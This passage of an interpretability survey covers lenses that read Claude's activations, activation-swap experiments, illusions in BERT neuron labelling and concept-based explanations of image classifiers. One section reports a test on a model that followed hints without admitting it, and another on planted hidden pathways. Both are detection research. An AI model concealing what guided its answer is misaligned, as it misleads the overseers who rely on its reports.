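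The scaling also favours the smaller part. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the concept vector's length, so the team had to enlarge it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that the small part affects the answer far more per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

In a follow-up, the team swapped along the remainder while holding the relevant lens amounts at their original values in every layer, and the 5% fell to zero. They conclude that the remainder acts only through the lens directions. But in the last layers the lens vectors nearly coincide with the output vocabulary, so holding a word's amount constant there nearly fixes its score.

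Questions with an unspoken intermediate step provide better evidence. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, but it answers 6 after "spider" is replaced with "ant" in its activations. The lens was fitted to how activations affect the model's saying "spider" and "ant", so the fitting does not guarantee that the swap will change a number. For 90 such questions, the team built a vector for each intermediate from activations on other prompts that implied it, and 25 lens entries typically explained 10–15% of the vector's variance. Swapping only that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, about the same as with pure lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, so it matters here too, although the rate fell to 6% when the team held the lens amounts constant.

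The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "eight". In that case, swapping the intermediate should start to work at the same depth as swapping the answer. In Claude, the intermediate swap started to work earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. When the outside reviewer repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts, so this explanation may hold in some cases.

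The swaps do not always carry over to new questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, for instance France for China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words succeeded least often. The model may handle small numbers differently, or its representation of them may not match the lens vectors for number tokens.

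### Information the lens misses

A word can appear in the reading even when the model doesn't use it for the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" was among the top words whether the model had to continue the passage or name a famous author who wrote in that language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The model must therefore have used other information about the language to write the continuation.

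An empty reading is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When the model continued a text with lines of limited width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no number words appeared in the reading, and swapping them had no effect. Number words appeared once the team asked how long the lines were.

Gurnee and colleagues list several other limits. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates these concepts. At some positions the top words make no sense to them, and they don't know whether this is noise, a concept without a one-token name, or something real they failed to recognise. Readings from the first third of the network are mostly unintelligible. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they do and the average derivative across so many later layers is too crude to find it.

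### The outside review and replications

The outside reviewer finds the swaps of intermediate steps convincing and regards the lens as an approximation of a working memory where the model stores partial results. He or she expects it to miss concepts and return false positives, and recommends it for suggesting hypotheses more than for confirming them. The reviewer also questions the English words that the lens finds when Claude works in Chinese, because English tokens may have longer output vectors, which would raise them in a ranking based on inner products.

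The reviewer reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using only 25 texts. Their replication also shows how much the vocabulary limits what one can find. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including several that mean "what does it mean". These ranked high on ambiguous text, for example at the line break after a line of verse, just before words for "song" or "poem". When the team reduced them, the model got worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading, although the edit may simply have disrupted the model. The reviewer suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent the same thing but have no single token that the lens could return for it.

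A reader who commented on the review tested the lens on a Qwen2.5-7B model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, and a method that uses only the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On controls with nothing to detect, the lens scored 0.591, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this result chance, although the whole interval is above 0.5, the usual score for guessing on such a scale.

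*J-Space* (2026) compared the two lenses on a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, using a sentence about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. This fits Anthropic's finding that the correction helps most before the late layers, though the result comes from a single prompt.

For image patches, the correction made no such difference. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* describes a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 39 photographs, none of which contained a lamp. Asked whether there was a lamp, the model always said yes. The author then looked up where the relevant words ranked among the 32,000 vocabulary items at the image positions:

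| Object | Jacobian lens, median rank | Logit lens, median rank |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 | about 11 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent and not named | 430 | 3,142 |

The plain logit lens separated the groups at least as well, so the finding that LLaVA distinguishes real objects from suggested ones does not depend on the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian was necessary only inside the vision encoder, which has no output vocabulary. There the logit lens did no better than chance, while a lens fitted to each encoder layer could pick the right word out of 45. The fitted lens worked only after the author subtracted each word's average score across images, because some words scored high on every image, much like the hub vectors in LatentLens.

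### Can a successful swap mislead?

Changing an activation along some direction can have the expected effect even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) constructed such a case. Researchers who cite these swaps as evidence assume that the expected effect means the model normally uses the direction.

Their network turns a number x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is normally always 0. If we replace the component of input 1's activation along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from input 5, the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, as if the direction had represented x. The output changes because the replacement adds half the difference between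 the inputs' first numbers to the second number.

To look for the same effect in a real model, the team gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone. The right next word is "Mary". They searched for single directions that would make the model prefer "John" to "Mary" when copied from a sentence with the names in the opposite order:

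| What they copied | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation inside one MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

As in the small network, most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that cannot influence the output on its own. Even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, the team found a direction in it with a stronger effect. The residual stream direction, by contrast, still had an effect of 127.5% after a similar removal. Makelov and colleagues argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to the problem because all information at a position has to pass through it.

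In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to the third number of the small network, which everyone agrees transmits the input. Part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has no effect on the output. Without that part, copying from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction too. They consider such cases a normal feature of distributed representations. They also interpret the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find any structure in the MLP, because similar searches in their own work had reached about 85%.

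Their objection weakens the test more than it weakens the worry behind it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models, which made the question easier to settle. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, but an edit could activate them. When they searched for the direction with the best effect on sentences about "he" and "she", 81–100% of the successful edits depended mainly on a planted pathway, as long as the pathway was of a kind that showed up in individual units. The edited activations were not unusually far from normal ones, so distance could not identify the false successes.

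How often this happens seems to vary among unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where the search had to avoid the direction the model was known to use. The low rates do not rule out pathways whose units all stay within their normal range, because those are harder to detect.

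The Jacobian lens is safer than these searches because Gurnee and colleagues edit the residual stream and did not choose their directions for success on the test questions. A lens vector also cannot contain the exact mixture found in the small network. A direction that never affects later activations has a derivative of zero in every text, so J_ℓᵀ u has no component along it. But a direction may have no effect in one computation and affect others, and an average over 1,000 texts can combine it with directions that matter for the question being tested. The risk is probably greatest for swaps at double strength, which push the activation further from anything the model would compute by itself.

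### Concepts longer than one token

The lens takes its labels from the vocabulary, so it can only label concepts that have a one-token name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "photoperiodism", which a tokenizer may split into several pieces. In Claude, "photosynthesis" shows up only as "phot".

The obvious remedy, a derivative for the whole word, runs into a difficulty. The model produces the later pieces only after it has written the first ones, so their probability depends on text that does not exist yet. Gurnee and colleagues' template lens avoids this by using examples. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that break off just before the word would come. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages to get μ_w, then computed the entry

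t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ is the average over all words, Σ describes how the activations vary around it, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives the direction that best separates passages leading up to this word from the others. If the activations were normally distributed, Stein's lemma implies that the formula would give roughly the average derivative of the word's probability, which links it to the Jacobian lens.

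On 126 questions with an unstated intermediate answer of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens performed much worse as that answer got longer, while the template lens performed about the same. The template lens also made new swaps possible. For example, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping only the first tokens of the two names did not produce this change.

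With the longer vocabulary, each entry depends on passages that another model wrote. The method is also correlational again, so it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does. A few words appeared near the top for many unrelated texts, and the team simply deleted them from the dictionary. Even at the last layer, the word the model was about to write was among the top ten in only 67% of cases.

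### Describing an activation in free text

A language model can also describe the activation in its own words, without a fixed list of labels. Some methods copy the activation into a prompt, as InSPEcT does with soft prompts. Others train a model to answer questions about activations, or train two models together, one that describes the activation and one that rebuilds it from the description. These descriptions can express relations between concepts, which a list of words cannot. But a language model can write a plausible sentence from very little information, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods may confabulate, or report things that are not in the activation. Training both models together makes this worse, because the second can learn to use details that the first invented.

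Their own version, the oracle lens, tries to limit this freedom. They first trained a model to convert phrases into template vectors and froze it. They then trained a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases whose positively weighted vectors add up to as much of the activation as possible. Because the frozen model already fixes the meaning of each phrase, the oracle cannot improve its reconstruction by giving phrases new meanings.

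On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight. Just before the last line of a faulty function, one phrase was "TypeError: dictionary changed", the error the code would cause. When the team let Haiku continue from the same position, it only wrote the next line of code. The phrase therefore did not predict the upcoming text, which suggests that the activation contained something about the fault. It is less clear whether the activation specified this particular error or the oracle filled in the details. One could test this by replacing "dictionary" with "list" in the phrase and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse.

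The commenter who tested the Jacobian lens on hidden hints reports a clearer failure in several models they had trained to put the same activations into words. When they removed the written reasoning from the transcripts, these models gave the same output for every activation. The Jacobian lens, which does not use a model to write descriptions, still scored 0.620, but removing random passages of the same length instead gave about 0.59.

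## One BERT neuron, three text collections, three meanings

The methods so far start with an activation and search for labelled vectors that resemble it. Researchers also work in the opposite direction. They pick a neuron, which here means a single number in the activation, then run thousands of texts through the model and read the ones for which that number is highest. If these top-activating examples have something in common, they name the neuron after it.

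Here the reference dictionary is a collection of texts, and each entry is the activation of one sentence. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the meaning researchers assign to a neuron can change completely depending on which collection they use. The paper introduced the term "interpretability illusion" to research on language models.

### Neuron 221

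The team used the base version of BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers. BERT puts a special marker in front of each input, and the team took the last-layer activation at this marker to represent the whole sentence. The score of a sentence with activation x along a direction v is the inner product of x and v. For neuron 221, v has a 1 in position 221 and zeros elsewhere, so the score is simply that number. These are the kinds of sentences that scored highest:

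| Collection | Sentences | Highest-scoring sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill" |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Events introduced by a date, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940 |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie |

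Someone who had only the Quora questions would probably conclude that the neuron detects song titles. The Wikipedia passages suggest that it detects historical events, or just sentences that begin with a date. The novels suggest none of these, although the model was the same in all three cases.

### Random directions are just as readable

To measure how common this is, the team added 203,736 sentences from a random part of Wikipedia, for a total of 624,712. Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from but not which of these three types it was. A pattern could be any property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

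| Type of set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four collections, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

A random direction mixes all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, so there is no reason to think that BERT learned to use it for a concept. Yet its top sentences were as easy to name as those of a real neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the original paper gives no confidence intervals for this comparison. With so few sets, the true rate could be from about 60% to 90% for neurons and 65% to 90% for random directions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Both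 rates are still far above the rate for random sentences. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is poor evidence that the neuron has a special role, because most random directions produced one too.

The neurons may have done no better partly because they are individual numbers in the residual stream, which have no built-in meaning. The experiment did not cover neurons inside an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately and so gives single neurons a better chance of having a meaning of their own.

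### Why every collection gives a convincing answer

This happens partly because each collection occupies its own region of activation space. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which of the four collections a sentence came from, using only the sentence's activation. The sentences with the most extreme activations in a given direction therefore come from a different region for each collection.

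This explains why the readings differ, but not why each one looks coherent. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the coherence is local. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the top ten may all come from one cluster. If so, a top sentence should be about as similar to the other top sentences as it is to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The team measured how much these two sets of similarities overlapped. The average overlap score was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0004). Sets with a pattern scored higher in every collection, though the difference was less certain in the two from Wikipedia.

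A few unusual sentences also recurred for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. The hub vectors in LatentLens also turn up in many readings, but they tend to lie near the centre, whereas these questions recur because they are extreme. The three most frequent questions are all about songs or a television show and have titles or lyrics in quotation marks, so neuron 221's apparent response to song titles may reflect what is unusual on Quora. But outliers cannot fully explain the illusion, because it persisted after the team removed the most distant 10% of questions.

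The annotators also contributed some error. The most lenient one found 1.6 patterns per set and the strictest found 0.56. But leniency alone cannot explain the gap between 80% and 14%, because the annotators did not know which sets were random.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a concept can be arranged in activation space. We can picture activation space as a map where each sentence is a point, with Quora questions in the north and sentences from novels in the south. The neuron's activation increases toward the east.

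A **global concept direction** tracks the same concept everywhere on the map. If sentences with the word "would" become steadily more common toward the east in both the north and the south, then east is a global direction for "would".

A **dataset-level concept direction** tracks a concept only in the region of activation space that one collection occupies. For example, physics might become more common among Quora questions as the neuron's activation increases, but be equally rare at every activation level in novels. The neuron could then be used to detect physics in Quora questions but not in novels.

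A **local concept** is a cluster without a direction. Suppose that questions about tax lie in the north-west, questions about cooking in the middle of the north, and questions about songs in the north-east, at the edge of the map. No topic increases steadily from west to east, but the ten easternmost questions are all about songs. The ten easternmost sentences from the novels come from whichever cluster lies farthest east in that collection. An arrow pointing north-west would end in another cluster and look just as meaningful, which is why random directions pass the same test.

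To look for real directions, the team sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. They did this for every neuron and 915 common tokens:

| Collections in which the trend is steady | Share of neuron–token pairs |
|---|---|
| A given one | 23–30% |
| A given two | 7–11% |
| A given three | 3–4% |
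| All four | 1.9% |

Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, and two of these are steady, so chance alone would produce a steady trend 1.7% of the time in a single collection. The actual rates of 23–30% show that many neurons have real trends within a collection. Few of these trends appear in all four collections, but those that do are unlikely to be due to chance. If the trends in the four collections were unrelated, about 0.06% of pairs would have steady trends in the same direction in all four, but about 1.6% did.

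BERT thus appears to have some global directions, although the tokens with the most of them are mainly common words such as "can", "is" and "are". Reading top sentences is a poor way to find such directions. A sentence involves many concepts, so ten sentences that score high for one reason may share a more noticeable but unrelated property. A direction that combines ten global concepts could also have one top sentence for each, and a reader would see no pattern.

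### Mixing the collections

One remedy is to draw the examples from varied text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their study of GPT-2 and Pythia may avoid the illusion because it used varied text and more specialised neurons. They studied next-token neurons, which are MLP neurons whose output weights point strongly toward the vocabulary vector of one token, such as "go". Researchers can label such a neuron before reading any examples, and its effect on the output is a reason to expect it to behave consistently across texts.

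Neo and colleagues took their examples from 10,000 prompts in the Pile, a collection that combines books, code, academic writing and other sources. All 50 sets of top prompts they checked came from at least two sources, and most came from four or more. They acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all occurred in one kind of text, and that they did not study weaker activations. Variety also did not guarantee accurate descriptions. They had GPT-4 describe when certain attention heads activate these neurons, and its descriptions predicted the heads' activity on new prompts with an average score of 0.575, where guessing gives about 0.5.

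The BERT results also suggest that mixing collections can hide some of a neuron's meanings. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top-ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one collection scored higher than every top sentence from the other. Merging two such collections would produce a top ten drawn entirely from one of them, and the neuron would seem to have a single meaning. It is safer to list the top examples for each collection separately.

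*NeuronScope* (2026) addresses a related problem by treating a neuron's top examples as a mixture of several concepts and describing each one separately. This helps when the examples include the different meanings, but it cannot recover a meaning that appears only in text left out of the collection.

### Do automatic descriptions still depend on the text?

Language models now do most of this naming, usually for the latents of sparse autoencoders. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) drew the examples from different collections, using the Pile, general web text (C4), Wikipedia and program code. Unlike the patterns in BERT, the descriptions stayed similar across collections by two automatic measures. However, the scores for how well a description predicts its latent's activity varied between collections. Across two models and four ways of scoring, the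 share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between latents ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, where anything below 0.5 counts as poor.

Some latents may be specific to one kind of text, which would lower these values without any measurement error. But the Pile and C4 both consist largely of general text, and the ten best-scoring latents on one overlapped with the ten best on the other less than expected by chance. Even a new random draw of examples from the same collection gave values of only −0.08 to 0.35. Much of the instability therefore comes from the particular examples rather than the type of text. The BERT study would have benefited from a similar check, such as comparing a neuron's top sentences in two random halves of the Quora questions.

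The similarity of the descriptions is also hard to interpret. One of the two measures was the cosine between their text embeddings, which can be high even for unrelated items, as it can with activations. The relevant baseline is the similarity between descriptions of different latents.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence that descriptions of latents carry over to other text collections. The team tested descriptions derived from chat conversations on the Pile, biology abstracts and replies by GPT-5. A language model judged whether each text had the described property, and its answers matched the latents' activity about equally well on all three. However, the test covered only 100 latents at a time, all active in more than 10% of the texts. Latents that common probably stand for general properties, while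 the meaning of rarer ones may depend more on the collection. In searches for texts by their properties, new descriptions based on the Pile or on chat improved the results mainly for similar kinds of text.

Individual latents can still respond to a much narrower range of text than their names suggest. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes one that is most active on the English phrase "living room" and inactive on the French equivalent. A collection of only English text would not show whether the latent responds to the room or to the English phrase. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered from a given text. The best ones were about 80% accurate on the kind of data used to select them, but their accuracy varied greatly on other datasets.

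Another check is to generate new texts instead of collecting them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model wrote texts similar to examples that activate a latent, and the sensitivity score was the share of new texts that also activated it. Some latents with a clear pattern in their top examples scored low. In early trials, giving the model an automatically generated description along with the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, so some descriptions must have been misleading about what the latent responds to.

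A description also has to be tested on text from outside the original collection. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) proposes drawing many random samples from a dataset, naming the neuron from each one, and reporting the set of names that covers most of the results. In an image model, this showed which neurons had one stable name and which had several plausible ones. But if every sample came from the Quora questions, the procedure might well give BERT's neuron 221 the name "song titles" each time, because the samples would all come from the same region of activation space.

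## Image classifiers explained with labelled concept sets

Readers gave BERT's neuron 221 its names by looking for a pattern in its top sentences. For an image classifier, people can instead mark every horse and every pool table in a set of photographs, and a program can then work out which concept fits a neuron best. The result depends on which concepts people marked and in which photographs.

### Naming a neuron by overlap

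Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several collections of labelled images into a probe dataset called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and for most of them people outlined the exact area in the picture. The method works on convolutional networks, in which each neuron computes a map of activations across the image. To name a neuron, one proceeds as follows:

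1. Find the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset.
2. In every image, mark the area above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the neuron and the concept share by the area that at least one of them covers.
4. Name the neuron after the concept with the highest result, provided it exceeds 0.04.

The threshold is lenient. If the neuron and the concept cover equally large areas, they need to share only about 8% of them.

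As a control, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the space of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so that each new direction mixed all the neurons. The rotation lost no information, but the number of different concepts with a matching direction fell by 80%. AlexNet's individual neurons therefore seem more readable than random directions, at least relative to Broden's concepts. In the BERT study, by contrast, random directions were as readable as neurons.

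Network Dissection's names for neurons are less reliable than descriptions written by people. Raters accepted its names for 71% of neurons in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, counting only neurons for which they had already confirmed a person's description. A second group of raters accepted the human descriptions for 91% and 82% of these neurons, respectively. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden, which has too few simple colours and textures to describe what those neurons detect.

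### TCAV and its test against random examples

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, finds a direction for a concept instead of a name for a neuron. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. A user collects pictures of, say, striped things, plus a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For an image x with activation f(x), the sensitivity of class k to the concept is the derivative of the class's score h_k along v:

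S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 for zebras and stripes means a small step toward "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra images.

A high score means little on its own, because any two sets of pictures produce some vector. At the layer just before the output, the class score is a linear function of the activation, so its derivative is the same for every image and even a random direction gets a score of exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and keep the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

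They also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was right. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people used saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, they were right 52% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

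The significance test changes the random pictures but keeps the same concept pictures. It can therefore reject a meaningless direction, but it cannot show whether someone else's pictures of striped things would have given a different direction.

### One scene classifier, two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) changed the probe dataset and kept the network the same. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The two datasets were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both part of Broden.

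Network Dissection found names for 123 neurons with both ADE20k and Pascal. The two names were very different for 60 of these neurons according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. For example, seven neurons were labelled "pool table" with ADE20k, but with Pascal they were labelled airplane, ceiling, horse (neuron 239), food, bird, motorbike and television.

The team also fitted a simple model that predicts the network's answer from the concepts people had marked in each image, with a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. These were the most important concepts for three scenes:

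| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

Part of the reason is base rates, the share of images that contain a concept. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The team fitted the model on 60% of each dataset, which included roughly 730 dog images from Pascal and 60 from ADE20k. Because the penalty favours concepts that improve many predictions, "dog" is much more likely to appear in an explanation based on Pascal.

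Base rates also limit the scores in Network Dissection. A neuron's marked area covers about 0.5% of the dataset by construction. If a concept covers 0.01%, the overlap score cannot exceed 0.02, even if the neuron responds to every instance. Only concepts that cover between about 0.02% and 12.5% of the dataset can therefore pass the threshold of 0.04. This weakens the team's conclusion that the neurons with two names don't simply respond to both concepts. The team drew that conclusion because only 7 of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both, but a neuron that responds to horses would still score low for "horse" in a dataset with few horses.

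Pascal's bedroom pictures also tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20k's show the whole room. To measure how well each dataset represents the network's normal input, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's last layer to reproduce its original predictions on the probe images. The retrained layer matched those predictions on only 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images, although it could use all of the network's features. For a bird classifier tested on pictures from the dataset it was trained on, the figure was 89.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe datasets that resemble the training data, which makes ADE20k the better choice here. They did not compare two random halves of ADE20k, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary sampling noise.

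### Different directions for the same concept

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors from two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, for 32 concepts that were common enough in both. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average area under the ROC curve (where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect) of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Yet the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. The network's activations have 512 numbers, so cosines between random directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.044. The vectors for "ceiling", with a cosine of 0.27, clearly have something in common, while those for "rock", at −0.02, look unrelated.

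Two vectors with a low cosine can still detect the same thing. Suppose the first number of an activation varies by about 1 between images and the second, independently, by about 0.01. The vectors (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, so they point in almost opposite directions. But the scores they give to images have a correlation of 0.98, because the second number varies so little. One could check for this by using the Pascal vectors to find the concepts in ADE20k images, and the ADE20k vectors to find them in Pascal images.

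Even if the two vectors are equally good detectors, TCAV could give them different scores. It measures the effect of moving the activation along the vector, and in this example most of that movement is in the second number, which barely varies across the images. The study compared the vectors, not their TCAV scores, so it doesn't show how often a conclusion such as "stripes matter for zebras" would change.

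### Are the concepts harder to learn than the classes?

Ramaswamy and colleagues' second argument is about the order in which a network could compute things. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first recognises these objects and then infers the room, which would be odd if the objects were harder to recognise than the room.

To test this, the team trained linear classifiers for the concepts on a network's features and compared them with the scene classifier by normalised average precision, which corrects for how common each concept is and equals 100% for a perfect classifier. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a dataset of 200 bird species, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The team also checked the five most important concepts in a published method's explanations of each of ten scenes. Of these 50 concepts,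 36 were harder to classify than the scene they explained, including all five for "bathroom" and all five for "kitchen".

The comparison somewhat favours the scene classifier. It learned from a dataset of 1.6 million photographs, and all its layers could be trained. Each concept classifier had only one trainable linear layer, and some had little more than ten positive examples. A low score may therefore reflect a shortage of labels. Small objects such as cups are also hard to detect from features that summarise a whole image.

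A network can also use a concept that is hard to learn, because weak clues add up. If 11 independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 92% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms reliably from objects that it detects poorly one by one. Contrary to Ramaswamy and colleagues' view, a concept's learnability is not a necessary condition for the network to use it.

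The result establishes that recognising a scene could explain recognising a concept, rather than the reverse. A classifier for "toilet" may succeed partly because it recognises bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest generating pictures with and without a concept and comparing the network's outputs, which would distinguish the two possibilities better than any measure of how easily the concept can be learned.

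### How many concepts people can use

The team also asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a picture and then choose which of four scenes the network had predicted. A comparison group saw example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
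| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When participants could choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones were right more often, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This limit is based mostly on preference, since predictions were about equally good with 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody tried the task with 64. The participants also knew little about machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. More troubling, even the best concept explanations beat a few example pictures by less than five points (last column).

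### Thousands of words, a few at a time

A large dictionary can still give short explanations. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, chosen for their frequency in web captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The text encoder can therefore supply an entry for any phrase without labelled pictures. SpLiCE subtracts the average image vector from a picture's vector and the average concept vector from each entry, much like the correction to LatentLens. It then rebuilds the picture's vector as a weighted sum of entries. The weights cannot be negative, and their total is subject to the same kind of penalty as in a sparse autoencoder. The sum usually contains 5 to 20 concepts.

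Bhalla and colleagues compared this dictionary with 15,000 random vectors. The random dictionary often did just as well, as measured by the cosine between the rebuilt vector and the original, so a close reconstruction is no evidence that the words are right. The word dictionary did much better when the team used the rebuilt vectors to classify pictures or match them with captions. Both tasks compare images with text vectors, which favours a dictionary of text vectors, but the word dictionary also did better when the team trained ordinary classifiers on the weights.

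In a standard image collection, SpLiCE listed "swimwear" and "bra" among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing concepts for "man" included "uniform" and "tuxedo". These lists suggested a hypothesis about the pictures that anyone could check without the dictionary. The researchers looked at the pictures and found at least 70 of 600 women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

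*PaCE* (2024) applies the same idea to language models. Before steering the model, it writes an activation as a sparse combination of entries from a large concept dictionary. *PaCE* argues that the activation already reflects a word's context and that the dictionary covers enough kinds of concepts to describe it. The interpretation therefore depends on the dictionary's coverage, and SpLiCE's random dictionary shows that coverage cannot be judged from how closely the combination fits the activation.

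### Bottlenecks that work with random words

A concept bottleneck model computes a score for each concept from the image's features z, then predicts the class from these scores alone. The weights on the scores are supposed to explain the prediction, for example that the model labelled a bird a cardinal because it is red and has a crest. In recent versions, a language model writes the list of concepts and a model such as CLIP supplies the scores.

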